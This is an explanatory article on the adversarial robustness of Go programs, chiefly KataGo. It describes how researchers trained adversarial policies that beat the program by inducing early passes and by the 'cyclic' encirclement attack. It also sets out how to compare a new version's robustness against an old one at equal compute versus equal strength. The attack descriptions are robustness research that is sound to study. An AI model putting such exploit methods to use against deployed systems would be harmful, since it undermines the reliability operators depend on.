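# Comparing the robustness of AI systems at equal strength when training changes the compute they need

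## Go programs, search and adversaries that beat them

The robustness of an AI system is how well it holds up against someone who is trying to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by building an attacker, running it against the system many times and counting the failures. Comparing the robustness of a new version with that of the old one is harder, because a change in training may make the new version more skilful and also reduce the computation it needs to reach any given level of skill. The best data on such comparisons come from the board game Go, where skill, computation and failures can all be measured.

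In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty, and a player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. At the end, each player scores one for every point they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a few extra to compensate for moving second. Computers overtook the best humans in 2016 and 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champions Lee Sedol (4–1) and Ke Jie (3–0). Most research on attacks concerns KataGo, a later open-source program whose design David Wu described in a 2019 paper.

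### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo uses the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). KataGo would play well if it always chose the move with the highest probability, but it plays much better if it first looks ahead.

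The looking ahead is called Monte Carlo tree search, and it grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes it, each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every fork taking the move *m* with the highest value of

$$\text{priority}(m) = q(m) + 1.1 \times p(m) \times \frac{\sqrt{T}}{n(m) + 1}$$

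Here *q(m)* is the average evaluation of the positions found so far beyond move *m*, *p(m)* is the probability the policy gave that move, *n(m)* is the number of earlier steps that went through it, and *T* is the total number of earlier steps through all the moves at that fork. When the walk leaves the tree, KataGo adds one new position there and includes the network's evaluation of it in the averages.

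Suppose, for example, that the search has spent 100 steps on a position, 95 on move A and 5 on move B. The policy gave A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.1, and their average evaluations so far are 0.55 and 0.50. With the bonus added, A scores 0.55 + 0.07 = 0.62 and B scores 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, so the next step goes to B, although its average evaluation is lower. A third move with a policy probability of 0.001 and no steps yet would get a bonus of just 0.011, and the search would very likely skip it. So search can correct the network's first guess, but it relies on the same network both to choose where to look and to evaluate what it finds.

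When the search budget runs out, KataGo picks a move at random, with higher odds for the moves it searched most. During training, KataGo plays itself. Its policy learns to match the search results, and its value learns to predict the winner. Apart from positions its developers add by hand, KataGo learns only from positions that come up in these games against itself.

Search is usually measured in *visits*, each of which is one of the steps just described. KataGo can keep part of the tree from its previous move, and the steps carried over also count as visits. The forum thread *KataGo V1.3* gives an example in which a program set to four visits stops after three new steps because it has carried over one. A program set to one visit does no search and plays directly from the policy.

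Visits are a convenient measure of *inference compute*, the computation a trained system spends on each move, as long as the network stays the same. But they can be very misleading when comparing different networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements showing that one evaluation by a 40-block KataGo network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as one by a 6-block network.

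### Strength and Elo

*Strength* here means average-case skill, or how well a system does against ordinary opponents. It usually comes as an Elo rating, a number whose differences predict results. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A is rated 2,400 and B 2,000, the exponent is −1 and A should score 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is ten wins for every loss. The prediction depends only on the gap between the ratings, so it is the same for players rated 4,400 and 4,000.

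Go programs get higher Elo ratings when they search more. Wang and colleagues plotted Elo against visits for a range of KataGo networks and got roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of visits adds about the same number of points. The KataGo project's training site gives a rough guess of 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed. Under the Elo formula, a program with twice the time should therefore beat the same program without the extra time in 70 to 81% of games.

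Using a rating, though, means assuming that skill can be measured on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more reliably. Ordinary players fit this assumption well enough for ratings to be useful, but the players described next don't fit it at all.

### Training a player to beat one program

The basic finding about KataGo's robustness comes from Wang and colleagues, who posted it in 2022 and published it in 2023. They trained a player solely to beat a particular copy of KataGo. Such a player is called an *adversary*, or adversarial policy, and its opponent is the *victim*. The *attack success rate* is the share of games in which the adversary makes the victim fail, which in Go means the share the adversary wins, so a lower rate is better for the victim.

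The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could also run the victim's network on any position it chose, without seeing the network's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-source program has at least this much access. The victim did not change throughout, as is normal for released software.

The adversary trained much as KataGo did, with a few changes. It played against the victim instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit the victim and not to copy it. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the searcher does, which would have been wrong here, so at the victim's turns the adversary's search drew moves from the victim's own policy. This only approximated the victim's play because it left out the victim's search, which would have taken far more compute to simulate.

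An adversary that starts from random weights loses every game against a superhuman program and so has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained theirs against an early, weak KataGo network and moved on to a later one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once they reached the strongest network available at the time, which played without search, they raised its visits in steps, up to 131,072.

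The first adversary this produced won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass early, while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use, and then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers then added a hard-coded rule to KataGo against premature passing. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits, and it beat the passing adversary in all 1,000 of their games. The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and got a second adversary that used an entirely different method.

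With 600 visits a move, this second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. It won 95.7% against the patched version. Giving KataGo much more search lowered the adversary's win rate, but not to near zero. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and an earlier checkpoint trained with under 8% already won 94% of games against the patched version.

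### The cyclic attack on the board

The second adversary plays badly from its first moves. In one game that a Go expert on the team analyzed move by move, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one corner region of the board. The group would normally count as dead, and KataGo surrounded it. Over the rest of the opening and well into the middle game, KataGo's surrounding stones joined into a closed loop around the group.

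From move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves slowly building a second ring of stones around KataGo's loop. KataGo had simple ways to save the loop up to move 189, and someone who had played for a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 it could no longer save the loop, so it lost the game.

In a typical loss, KataGo's network estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures a big group. The margins are large whichever side wins, because the adversary is far behind unless it makes that capture. Among the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website where Wang and colleagues post their game records, most of the adversary's wins against the patched program at 4,096 visits are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by 155.5 and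 231.5.

Wu suggests that such a strong program misses something so simple because networks of this kind have trouble judging a group that loops round and connects to itself, and because such groups rarely come up in normal play. There is some direct evidence for the first reason. Wang and colleagues took positions with a closed loop and changed the colour of a stone or two, which broke the loop but left the score and the best next moves almost exactly the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. If such groups are rare, that would explain why self-play never fixed the problem, though nobody has shown that this is the full cause.

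### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, sat down against the cyclic adversary and won both published games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. (It did have one handicap, since its search was still predicting the moves of KataGo and not those of a human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.)

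A single Elo rating cannot describe the adversary's results against both the program and people. Its 97.3% score against the program corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would rate it 620 points above a program that no human can match. Its results against people would rate it thousands of points lower.

People could learn the attack as well. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, studied the adversary's games and then played the same strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS, a KataGo program run by someone outside the team. He also won when he gave the bot three, five and nine free stones at the start.

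For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two free stones in a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), put their worth at about 17 points and noted that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the next two, which surprised people in the Go world, according to the news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The KataGo of 2026 is not the bot that Pelrine played, so the comparison is loose. Still, the gap between needing two stones and giving away nine is very large, and general Go skill does not account for it.

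### Two different measurements

Strength is an average. Write *D* for the ordinary population of opponents and *s(v, o)* for the expected score of system *v* against opponent *o*. Then average-case and worst-case performance are

$$\text{average}(v) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\,[\,s(v,o)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{worst}(v) = \min_{o}\; s(v,o)$$

A rare opponent barely affects a program's average score. If one player in a thousand knows the cyclic attack and wins with it every time, the average drops by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little to detect in a normal set of rating games, but the program's minimum score across opponents drops to zero. Attacks can be this rare in practice. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

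Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries that beat later KataGo networks with defences against the cyclic attack, even though there were decent reasons to expect the two measurements to move together in Go. Their paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by much of the same team, lists several. Go programs are far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is adversarial, so playing well and resisting an opponent should be the same skill. Idealised forms of self-play also provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though real self-play evidently stops short of that.

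The worst case is also much harder to measure. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and nobody can check every possible opponent to find the most damaging one. Researchers can train an adversary and see how often it wins, but this shows only that the victim is at least that exploitable. The victim may be much more exploitable than that. The patched KataGo won every game against the passing adversary and then lost 95.7% of its games to the next one, though its strength had hardly changed. An attack success rate therefore applies only to a particular adversary, victim and amount of search.

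In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official networks built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and described them as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". KataGo's public ratings compare networks at equal visits, and a tester comparing robustness would probably also give the old and new networks identical search, check their ratings, and run adversaries against both. But users choose the amount of search, and they have a reason to reduce it when a network is more efficient. This leaves open whether a new version is more robust if it plays better and loses less often to attacks at the same search budget.

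## Why equal compute and equal strength can give opposite answers

Whether such a version is more robust in practice depends on how much search people run it with. More search makes a Go program both stronger and harder to exploit. Someone who installs a better network and then cuts the search therefore gains some robustness from the new training but loses some from the reduced search. If the loss is bigger than the gain, the program is easier to exploit than it was before the upgrade.

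### Splitting the change into two parts

*V*(*c*) is the attack success rate against a system that uses inference compute *c*. If *V*<sub>old</sub>(512) is 40%, the adversary wins 40% of its games against the old system at 512 visits. A system's *threshold compute* is the least inference compute at which it reaches a stated strength, such as a particular Elo rating. The old and new systems have threshold computes *c*<sub>old</sub> and *c*<sub>new</sub>. Estimating these takes some care, but we assume for now that a tester knows both and that the adversaries for the two systems are equally well trained.

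In an *equal-compute comparison*, the tester gives both systems the same compute, here *c*<sub>old</sub>, and calculates *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>) − *V*<sub>old</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>). In an *equal-strength comparison*, the tester gives each system its own threshold compute and calculates *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>new</sub>) − *V*<sub>old</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>). In both comparisons, a negative number means the new system is more robust.

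A bit of algebra connects them. Take the equal-strength difference, add *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>), subtract it again, and group the terms:

$$V_{\text{new}}(c_{\text{new}}) - V_{\text{old}}(c_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{[V_{\text{new}}(c_{\text{old}}) - V_{\text{old}}(c_{\text{old}})]}_{\text{change at equal compute}} + \underbrace{[V_{\text{new}}(c_{\text{new}}) - V_{\text{new}}(c_{\text{old}})]}_{\text{effect of the search no longer needed}}$$

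The left bracket is the change in the attack success rate when someone installs the new system and keeps the search budget at *c*<sub>old</sub>. The right bracket is the further change when they reduce the budget to *c*<sub>new</sub>, which is all the new system needs to reach the stated strength.

The identity holds for any game and any adversary, whether or not search helps. A tester needs only three measurements to make both comparisons: the old system at *c*<sub>old</sub>, the new one at *c*<sub>old</sub>, and the new one at *c*<sub>new</sub>. An error in the new system's rate at *c*<sub>old</sub> would move points from one bracket to the other but cancel out of the equal-strength result.

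### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the old system needs 512 visits to reach the stated strength, and an adversary beats it in 40% of games there. At 512 visits the new system loses only 25% of its games to an adversary. But the new system needs just 64 visits to reach the same strength, and at 64 visits it loses 55%. In percentage points, the identity gives

$$55 - 40 = (25 - 40) + (55 - 25) = -15 + 30 = +15$$

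The new system is 15 points better at equal compute and 15 points worse at equal strength. From the equal-compute result, a developer could truthfully announce that the upgrade cuts losses to adversaries by more than a third. But a user who installed the upgrade and turned the search down to 64 visits would go from losing 40 of every 100 attacked games to losing 55.

The visit counts are realistic, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits. The eightfold saving is less realistic. KataGo's rough figure of 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling of speed implies that a program loses about 450 to 750 points when its search drops from 512 visits to 64. The new system would have to be about that much stronger than the old one at 512 visits, which is a lot for a single release. But several releases could together gain that much, and a smaller saving can still produce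 a reversal if the improvement at equal compute is also small.

Testing at more than one budget doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose the old system loses 80% of attacked games at 64 visits. The new system is then 25 points better at 64 visits, as well as 15 points better at 512, and it might be ahead at every budget in between. But the old system is below the stated strength at 64 visits, so nobody who needs that strength was running it with that budget. People who switch are moving from the old system at 512 visits to the new one at 64, and no equal-compute test compares those two.

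### When the sign flips

Let *G* be the new system's gain at equal compute, so *G* = *V*<sub>old</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>) − *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>). Let *L* be what it loses when the search goes down, so *L* = *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>new</sub>) − *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>). An improvement at equal compute turns into a regression at equal strength exactly when

$$0 < G < L$$

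If an attack works about as well against deep search as against shallow search, then *L* is close to zero and the comparisons agree. A reversal is more likely with attacks that extra search mostly stops. Those attacks still matter, even though people can defend against them by searching more, because they become effective again when people search less.

It helps to count in halvings of the search budget. Suppose the attack success rate against the new system rises by *s* points each time the budget halves, and *c*<sub>new</sub> is *k* halvings below *c*<sub>old</sub>. Then *L* = *s* × *k*, and the sign flips when

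$$s \times k > G$$

In the invented example, going from 512 visits to 64 takes three halvings and raises the rate by 30 points, so *s* is 10. With *G* at 15, the new system loses its advantage after one and a half halvings, at about 181 visits, which is the break-even budget. At 300 visits, the new system would lose about 33% of attacked games and be stronger than the old system at 512, while using about 40% fewer visits. Below 181 visits, it would use even less compute but be easier to exploit than the old system was at 512.

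Real curves won't be this straight. An attack success rate can't exceed 100%, so a rising curve must eventually flatten, and a tester would have to measure at several points to find the break-even budget. Very high success rates also make regressions hard to detect. If the adversary already beats the old system in 97% of games, its success rate against the new one can be at most three points higher, even if the new system is much less robust.

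The reverse can happen too. Imagine that a developer trains a new system heavily on defence, at some cost to its ordinary play, so that it needs 2,048 visits to reach the strength the old system had at 512. It loses 50% of attacked games at 512 visits and 30% at 2,048. (These numbers are invented as well.) Now the identity gives

$$30 - 40 = (50 - 40) + (30 - 50) = +10 - 20 = -10$$

This system looks 10 points worse at equal compute but is 10 points better at equal strength. It does worse at 512 visits partly because it isn't yet playing at the stated level. Training that gives up some ordinary skill for resistance to attacks is quite plausible. Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network to resist attacks, using games against an adversary for 18% of its training games, and were more willing than KataGo's developer to make that trade.

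Threshold computes can also differ by much more than a factor of four. Tseng and colleagues built an experimental Go program on a vision transformer, an architecture from image recognition. This program is separate from the transformer networks that KataGo released in 2026. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, which is 512 times KataGo's superhuman threshold. An equal-compute test of these two programs at 512 visits would compare a superhuman player with a much weaker one, so it would be hard to tell how much of any difference came from robustness.

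### What the operator holds fixed

Equal compute is the right comparison if whoever sets the search budget keeps it the same after upgrading, and equal strength is the right one if they reduce it until the new system is only as strong as the old one.

Developers expect people to use a more efficient system both to get better play and to save compute. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses people's Go games, moved its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network about a week after the network's 2026 release. It did not change the number of playouts (new search steps, excluding those carried over from the previous move) at each quality level. The service reports much stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". It took the whole gain as better play, so an equal-compute comparison is the right one for its users.

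When they announced version 17 of the chess program, Stockfish's developers told users of version 14 that they could now analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. This is a claim about threshold compute, although the developers didn't put it in those terms. A user who upgrades to analyse faster at the same quality moves from *c*<sub>old</sub> to *c*<sub>new</sub> and needs the equal-strength comparison.

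The same announcement also gives version 17's advantage over version 16 as up to 46 Elo points. For the next two releases, the developers describe the gain over the previous version as better play and give no figure for time saved. They put it at up to 46 Elo points for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19. A rating gain and a time saving are largely two ways of describing one improvement. If each doubling of search is worth *E* points, a system that is *g* points stronger at equal search can reach the old strength with about *g*/*E* fewer doublings:

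$$c_{\text{new}} \approx c_{\text{old}} \times 2^{-g/E}$$

At KataGo's rough rate, a network that is 200 points stronger could match its predecessor with 40 to 57% of the search. Chess engines will have a different rate. So even when a developer mentions only a gain in strength, users can choose to run the new network with less search and keep the old strength. A robustness test at the old amount of search won't apply to those users.

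These examples show how people can use an improvement, but not how their choice affects robustness, because nobody is attacking a person's game review. Stockfish's figure also describes only what users could do. It's unclear how many analyse in a sixth of the time and how many let the program think for as long as before.

### When visits don't cost the same

Some operators hold neither visits nor strength fixed. They have a clock or a hardware bill. KataGo had 20 seconds a move in its match against Shin Jin-seo, for example, and under a limit like that a program gets however many visits fit. Operators in this position need an *equal-cost comparison*. If one visit costs *t* (in seconds or in money) and the budget is *B*, the comparison is

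$$V_{\text{new}}(B / t_{\text{new}}) - V_{\text{old}}(B / t_{\text{old}})$$

In the original invented example, the new system matches the old one with 64 visits. If each visit with the new network takes twice as long, the new system completes 256 visits in the time the old one takes to complete 512. If the attack success rate keeps rising by 10 points each time the number of visits is halved, the new system loses 35% of attacked games at 256 visits.

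| What stays the same | Old system | New system | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 40% at 512 visits | 25% at 512 visits | −15 points |
| Cost | 40% at 512 visits | 35% at 256 visits | −5 points |
| Strength | 40% at 512 visits | 55% at 64 visits | +15 points |

The slower network doesn't affect the equal-strength result, because each system runs at its own threshold setting and the games come out the same whether the tester counts visits, seconds or dollars. The unit changes only how the 15 points are split between the two brackets, so an equal-compute result is hard to interpret unless the tester names the unit. The split is −15 + 30 when the tester counts visits, but −5 + 20 when the tester counts cost, because the new system then starts from 256 visits and there is less search to remove.

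The size of one KataGo network's lead over another can depend on whether compute is measured in visits or seconds. In May 2024 the project uploaded the first of its b28 networks, which run more slowly than the earlier b18 networks. The project described the b28 networks as "by far the strongest nets so far on a per-visit basis". Their lead is smaller at equal time because they are slower, though users' tests suggested that they would still be stronger.

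By contrast, KataGo's *Releases*, the project's release notes, describes an early b18 network as about as strong as the older 60-block networks but much faster on many machines. On some computers its speed was between those of the 40-block and 60-block networks, and on others it was at least as fast as a 40-block network. The b18 and 60-block networks need about the same number of visits to reach a given level, so a tester who counted visits would find almost no saving, while one who counted seconds would find a saving that varied by machine.

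KataGo rates its networks at equal visits because of this dependence on hardware. Volunteers run the rating games on many different computers, and visits are easier to control. The project warns that this favours larger and slower networks, and suggests that users measure the speed difference on their own machines and correct for it. It also offers a rating graph at equal time, but warns that it might not be accurate.

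KataGo's announcement of the 2026 transformer networks included no figures for their strength or efficiency, and any figures would soon have been out of date. In August the project released a software version with more speed optimizations for transformers. In September it reported that the networks were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training, and that it was testing fixes. Faster code reduces the computing time each visit takes, while better training can reduce the number of visits needed. Within weeks, either can change how much compute a user needs, so a published comparison should name the network, the software version and the hardware.

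### Does equal strength punish efficiency?

One might object that the equal-strength comparison is unfair to the new system. It needs less search because it is better, and it could always search more, so giving it an eighth of the visits and then faulting it for losing more often seems to handicap it.

If the comparison punished efficiency as such, it would punish a program that simply ran faster, and it doesn't. KataGo once added support for TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running neural networks, which can often make the program 1.5 times as fast as its other options on strong Nvidia cards. The network and the search method stay the same. Count compute in seconds and let *r* be the speed-up. The faster program does in *c* seconds what the slower one does in *rc* seconds, so

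$$V_{\text{new}}(c) = V_{\text{old}}(rc) \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} / r$$

Putting the threshold into the left-hand equation gives *V*<sub>new</sub>(*c*<sub>new</sub>) = *V*<sub>old</sub>(*c*<sub>old</sub>), so the equal-strength change is exactly zero. That is the right answer. A user who takes the whole speed-up as saved time gets the same visits as before and plays the same games. An equal-compute comparison in seconds would report an improvement here, but only people who kept the clock where it was would get it. (Some of Stockfish's gains are of this kind too. Version 17 uses memory better on computers with several processors, where its developers measured speed-ups of up to 2.8 times.)

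A penalty appears only when the new network makes up for reduced search in ordinary games but not against attackers. Training on more ordinary games improves the network's first guesses in the positions that come up in them, so the program needs less search to keep its rating. An adversary steers towards positions that hardly ever come up in ordinary games, where the first guesses may be as bad as before. With less search, the program catches fewer of those mistakes, but its rating barely changes because the positions are so rare. This mechanism is plausible but not established, and how much it matters will depend on the attack.

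The objection is partly right. The equal-strength result describes the new system at the lowest-compute setting that is still strong enough, so an operator who would never use that setting can ignore it. A regression there also doesn't mean that the new training was a mistake. In the invented example, a user who wanted to be no easier to exploit than before could reduce the search to the break-even budget of 181 visits, about 35% of the old search, and still have a stronger program. A user who knew only the equal-compute result would have no reason to stop there, while one who knew only the equal-strength result might not upgrade at all. It therefore makes sense to publish both results, along with the break-even budget if the tester has measured at enough points to find it.

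The answer can change with the strength chosen for the comparison. When KataGo began merging different move orders that lead to the same position, so that it searched the position only once, it gained anywhere from nothing to nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware, the thinking time per move, and other factors. With an improvement like this, a program might need much less search at one level of play but only slightly less at another. Two users comparing the same systems at equal strength could therefore get opposite answers if one needs a program just above the best humans and the other wants the strongest analysis available.

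## Finding the compute at which each system reaches the level

A tester should choose the level of strength before seeing any attack results. The equal-strength comparison can favor different systems at different levels, so someone who already knows how often each system loses to adversaries could choose, perhaps unintentionally, a level that favors the new system. Once the level is set, finding each system's compute threshold requires only ordinary games.

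Other testers should also be able to reproduce the level. Defining it as "superhuman" involves a lot of guesswork, so it is safer to name a reference player and a score, such as 50% against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. It is also safer to write down the rules, the board size and the number of search threads (parallel workers that share one search).

### Rating every system in one pool

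The tester runs each system at several budgets, say 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 visits, and treats each combination of system and budget as a separate player. All of these players play the same opponents, including the reference player, because ratings from separate pools don't share a zero point. A rating of 3,900 in one pool may indicate the same strength as 3,700 in another.

The standard way to turn the results into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player *i* a positive number *γ<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

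$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}, \qquad \gamma_i = 10^{R_i/400}$$

Substituting the ratings *R* for the *γ*s gives the Elo formula again. If *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of games that *i* won against *j*, the tester looks for the ratings that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \, \log P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

over all the players at once. In a joint fit like this, a game between two opponents also carries information about everyone who has played either of them. Adding the same number to every rating changes nothing, so the tester can set the reference player to zero.

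A player who wins every game has no best-fitting rating, because a higher one always fits the results better. Bayesian versions of the method avoid this problem by starting with a mild assumption that the players are close in strength. Tseng and colleagues used one that comes with KataGo's code.

The number of games needed depends on how close they are. If one player wins a fraction *p* of *n* games, the standard error of the rating gap is roughly

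$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n \, p \, (1-p)}}$$

Between equal players, 75 games bring the standard error down to 40 points. Lopsided matches provide much less information per game. Wang and colleagues played 3,200 games between the 2022 KataGo network without search and an older network with 1,600 visits, and the network without search won only 27. By the formula above, the standard error of that gap is about 34 points. A little over 100 games between equal players would have given the same precision, so it is better to choose opponents and budgets that produce close games near the level.

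### From ratings to a threshold

Ratings rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of visits, so the tester interpolates on that scale. If a system is rated *R*<sub>1</sub> at *c*<sub>1</sub> visits, just below the level *R*\*, and *R*<sub>2</sub> at *c*<sub>2</sub> visits, just above it, then its threshold *c*\* satisfies

$$\log_2 c^* = \log_2 c_1 + \frac{R^* - R_1}{R_2 - R_1} \, \log_2 \frac{c_2}{c_1}$$

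Suppose a system is 30 points below the level at 64 visits and 170 points above it at 128. It then reaches the level 0.15 of a doubling above 64 visits, so its threshold is about 71 visits.

The threshold's standard error in doublings is the rating's standard error divided by the number of Elo points per doubling. With 40 points of error and 200 points per doubling, it is 0.2 doublings, or about 15%, since 2<sup>0.2</sup> is 1.15. A 95% interval is nearly twice as wide on the log scale and runs from 54 to 93 visits in this example.

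The same rating error causes a larger error in the estimated number of visits where extra search adds less strength. A 40-point error shifts the estimate by about 12% if doubling the visits adds 250 points, and by 20% if it adds 150.

An equal-strength comparison uses two thresholds. If each has an independent error of 0.2 doublings, their ratio is uncertain by 0.28 doublings, or about 22%. In practice the errors are not quite independent, because both systems played the same opponents. A tester can allow for this by redrawing the games at random with replacement, refitting all the ratings and recalculating both thresholds, and repeating this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each threshold and for their ratio.

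An error in the threshold affects the robustness result more when the attack success rate changes quickly with search. In the earlier invented example, the rate against the new system rose by 10 points with each halving of search, so an error of 0.2 doublings in its threshold would shift the result by 2 points. That shift is harmless when the regression is 15 points but serious when it is 3.

### The published thresholds for Go

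Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 KataGo network becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimated that two later KataGo networks are stronger than the best human at 64 visits, and that their vision transformer is slightly weaker than the best human at 32,768 visits. The table below gives the ratings behind these estimates, on the scale used by Go Ratings, a website that rates professional players. The highest rating any human had reached on that scale by May 2024 was 3,877.

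| Network | Visits | Estimated rating | Points above the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 | 2,738 | −1,139 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 8 | 3,063 | −814 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 512 | 4,500 | +623 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 5,124 | +1,247 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 | +74 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 64 | 3,967 | +90 |
| KataGo trained by Tseng and colleagues to resist attacks | 4,096 | 5,017 | +1,140 |
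| Vision transformer | 32,768 | 3,863 | −14 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 3,974 | +97 |

The networks are already superhuman at the round figures of 128 and 64 visits, so they match the human record with fewer. Interpolation between 8 and 512 visits puts the 2022 network level with the record at about 84 visits. If doubling the visits raises the later networks' ratings by the same amount, the December 2023 network reaches that level at about 52 visits and the May 2024 network at about 49. The 2022 network then needs about 1.6 times as many visits as the December 2023 network, rather than twice as many. The difference between 52 and 49 comes from a rating gap of only 16 points and may well be noise.

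These estimates also depend on which visit budgets the tester measures. For the 2022 network, each doubling adds about 108 points up to 8 visits, about 240 from 8 to 512, and about 208 from 512 to 4,096. Someone who measured only at 1 and 512 visits and assumed an equal gain per doubling between them would estimate that the network reaches the level at 56 visits instead of 84. Measuring at budgets that put the network slightly below and slightly above the level avoids most of this error.

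The vision transformer gains 111 rating points from its last doubling of visits, and interpolation puts its threshold at about 35,800 visits. Because that gain is so small, a rating error of 40 points would change the threshold by 28%. At 65,536 visits, the transformer is within 23 points of both later KataGo networks at 64 visits, so the three are close to equal in strength even though the transformer uses 1,024 times as many visits.

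At 4,096 visits each, the network that Tseng and colleagues trained to resist attacks is 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network it started from. By the slope above, it would need around 5,850 visits to catch up, or about 1.4 times as many. When the two networks played each other at 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of the games, which corresponds to a similar gap of about 115 points.

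### How the Go ratings reach the human scale

None of these KataGo networks got its rating by playing professionals. Wang and colleagues instead worked through a chain of comparisons:

1. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30 while using 80,000 visits a move. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would win at least 90% against the best living player, then rated 3,845, and so gave it 4,245.
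2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
3. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits. They assumed it would be at least as strong at 80,000 visits too.
4. They estimated that the early network gains 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, by extending its line on the rating graph.
5. The 3,200 lopsided games put the 2022 network without search 823 points below the early one at 1,600 visits.

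Subtracting 834 and 823 from 4,395 gives 2,738, the rating of the player in the table's first row. Tseng and colleagues then measured how far their own networks were above that player and added the difference.

Wang and colleagues point out that a 20–0 record only shows, with 95% confidence, a win rate above about 83%. That corresponds to a lead of 277 points, not the 400 they had allowed. Taking the 123-point difference off every rating would raise the 2022 network's threshold from 84 visits to about 120. The fourth step could be wrong in the other direction. It applies a gain of about 148 points per doubling far beyond the measured range, and if the true figure were 120, the threshold would fall to about 54 visits. These two fairly modest changes to the assumptions give thresholds that differ by more than a factor of two.

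An error in the anchor shifts all the networks together, so most of it cancels when a tester compares two KataGo networks with similar slopes. Less of it cancels when a tester compares the vision transformer with a KataGo network. A 100-point error would move the transformer's threshold by about 0.9 doublings and the KataGo network's by about 0.4, changing the ratio between the two thresholds by roughly 40%.

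The choice of anchor made an even bigger difference when Wang and colleagues tried to rate a private copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits. They compared it with two older Go programs and with Lee Sedol, and their estimates ranged from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman.

### Playing people directly

Tseng and colleagues also tested the vision transformer against people on the KGS server, using 65,536 visits a move and 64 search threads. The extra threads make it faster but somewhat weaker. KataGo's internal benchmarks suggest a loss of about 2 points per extra thread, or 126 points here, so they estimated this version at 3,848, slightly below the single-threaded version with half the visits. Over 1,000 ranked games it peaked at ninth place on the server, ahead of several KataGo bots whose settings are unknown.

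A server ranking is weak evidence about top-level strength. Strong professionals rarely play on KGS, and the transformer usually gave its human opponents a handicap of one to six stones. Wang and colleagues looked up the European rankings of some KGS players and found that the players ranked 6th and 39th in Europe were 25th and 26th on the server. They also warn that people may play less carefully there or get help from a program, and can play the same bot repeatedly until they learn to beat it.

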